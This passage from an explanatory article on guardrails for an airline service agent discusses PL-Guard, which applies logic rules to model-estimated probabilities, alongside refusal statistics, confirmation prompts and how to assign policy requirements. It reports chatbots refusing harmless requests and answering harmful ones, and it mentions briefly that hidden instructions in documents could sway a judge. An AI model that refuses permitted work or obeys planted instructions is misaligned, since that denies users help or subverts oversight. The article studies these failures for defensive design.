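ProbLog, a logic language for uncertain facts, then applies the rules. In one case, a user asks how to blow up a balloon, and the chatbot refuses. The model assigns a probability of 0.867 that the answer is a refusal and 0.621 that the context is harmless. Under one rule, refusing a harmless request is a mistake. The probability of a mistake is the product of the two, about 0.54. This exceeds the 0.5 threshold, so the system tells the chatbot to answer.

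Chatterji and colleagues compared four methods on 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, all with the model Phi-3:

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Model-based judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard answered 11 fewer harmful requests than the judge and refused 23 more harmless ones. Which is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Phi-3 is a small model from 2024, another language model graded the answers, and the test involved no tool calls, so the results are weak evidence of how a current agent would behave.

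The more useful result for builders is that they can tell whether a failure came from the rule or from the facts the model supplied. One user asked how to get another person's official record, and PL-Guard let the answer through. The model had put the probability of a harmful request at only 0.060 and of harmful instructions at 0.107, so the rule gave a score of 0.006. The rule had worked correctly on facts that were wrong. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding a fact about whether the user has permission to see the record. They also warn that the probabilities are uncalibrated, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the model is right nine times out of ten.

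This division suits the airline's compensation rule. A judge could decide whether "I want something back for the delay" counts as a request, so the customer wouldn't have to use the exact word "compensation". If it counts, a rule would unlock the voucher tool, and the 200-dollar limit would stay in code. The judge should get only the customer's own messages, so that a hidden instruction in a document can't influence it.

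### What people should confirm

Some questions have answers that only a person can give. User 17 knows which Paris trip to cancel, and a supervisor can decide whether a grieving customer deserves an exception. Each can answer only their own question, so user 17's click confirms that they want a refund, not that the airline permits one.

People who have to approve too many actions tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. A customer who cancels one ticket a year will probably read the confirmation prompt, but a developer whose coding agent asks for permission every few minutes may soon click "yes" out of habit. The prompts then interrupt the work without preventing mistakes.

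*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) treats review as a limited resource and selects a route for each action. If an airline employee needs two minutes per decision, they can make 240 decisions in an eight-hour day, enough for one decision in 2.4% of 10,000 conversations. The employee should review actions that are costly and hard to undo. Rules can handle calls that are clearly allowed or forbidden, and making an action reversible reduces the need for human review.

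The content of the question matters as much as the number of questions. In CAR-bench, the benchmark for in-car assistants, some tools require confirmation, and Hong and colleagues quote its rule that the agent must first list "the tool parameter and action details". For the airline that isn't quite enough. "Cancel ticket 206?" lists the only parameter, but few customers know their ticket numbers. A better box would read:

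```
Cancel your trip to Paris on 13 May (ticket 206)?
Refund: 180 dollars, to the card you paid with.
Your trip to Paris on 3 May (ticket 204) stays booked.
```

[Cancel the 13 May trip]   [Keep it]
```

The third line is there because user 17 has two similar tickets. A program can add it whenever the customer holds another ticket to the same city. All the details should come from the booking database, since a model that mixed up the tickets would probably describe the wrong one in the box as well. The buttons name the action because "OK" is easier to click without reading. If the customer can't undo the cancellation, that should appear in the box too.

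An employee who reviews a request needs to see the customer's original words, the proposed call and the rule that triggered the review. A summary by the model could leave out the detail that makes the request unusual.

### Assigning a requirement

The airline can go through its policy one requirement at a time:

1. Split the requirement into parts that each concern one kind of call or message.
2. If a program can decide a part from the call and the trusted state, write a rule. If it could do so after some rewording, compare what the new wording would wrongly block or miss with the errors a judge would make.
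3. If only a particular person knows the answer, and a mistake would be costly or hard to undo, have the software ask that person.
4. Give what remains to a judge, and add rules that limit the cost of a wrong verdict.
5. Try the result in record-only mode. If employees approve nearly everything they receive, look for a rule that could approve the routine cases.

Four requirements from the running example end up in different places:

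| Requirement | Can a program decide it? | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| Never cancel a ticket after the customer has flown part of the trip | yes, from the status of each leg | a rule |
| Give compensation only if the customer asks for it | the amount yes, the request no | a judge for the request, a rule for the tool and the amount |
| Give no information that didn't come from the user or a tool | only for amounts and dates, and only in part | a judge that reads each message, with templates for official summaries |
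| Cancel the trip that the customer means | no | the customer |

The rule about flown tickets doesn't need a model-based judge, and adding one would only produce false blocks. An employee may still make an exception for a customer who fell ill halfway through a trip, but should do it in the airline's own system so that the agent never needs the power to cancel such a ticket.

A wrong verdict by the judge on compensation costs at most 200 dollars per voucher, and a rule can limit each customer to one voucher per flight. The ban on unrequested offers applies to messages, so the judge that checks for invented information handles it.

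That judge has to read every message before the customer does, which delays each reply. The airline could limit it to messages about money, deadlines or the customer's rights, where a false statement does the most harm. The airline would then have to decide how the software recognises these messages. A keyword list would miss some, and a model would add another possible source of error.

Before user 17 is asked to confirm the cancellation, a model-based judge can compare the proposed ticket with the request. If user 17 wrote "3 May" and the model proposes ticket 206, the judge can send the call back so that user 17 never sees a confirmation box for the wrong ticket. If user 17 wrote only "my Paris trip", the judge has no date to check the ticket against, and the agent should ask for one first. In both cases, user 17 must still click to confirm before the ticket is cancelled.
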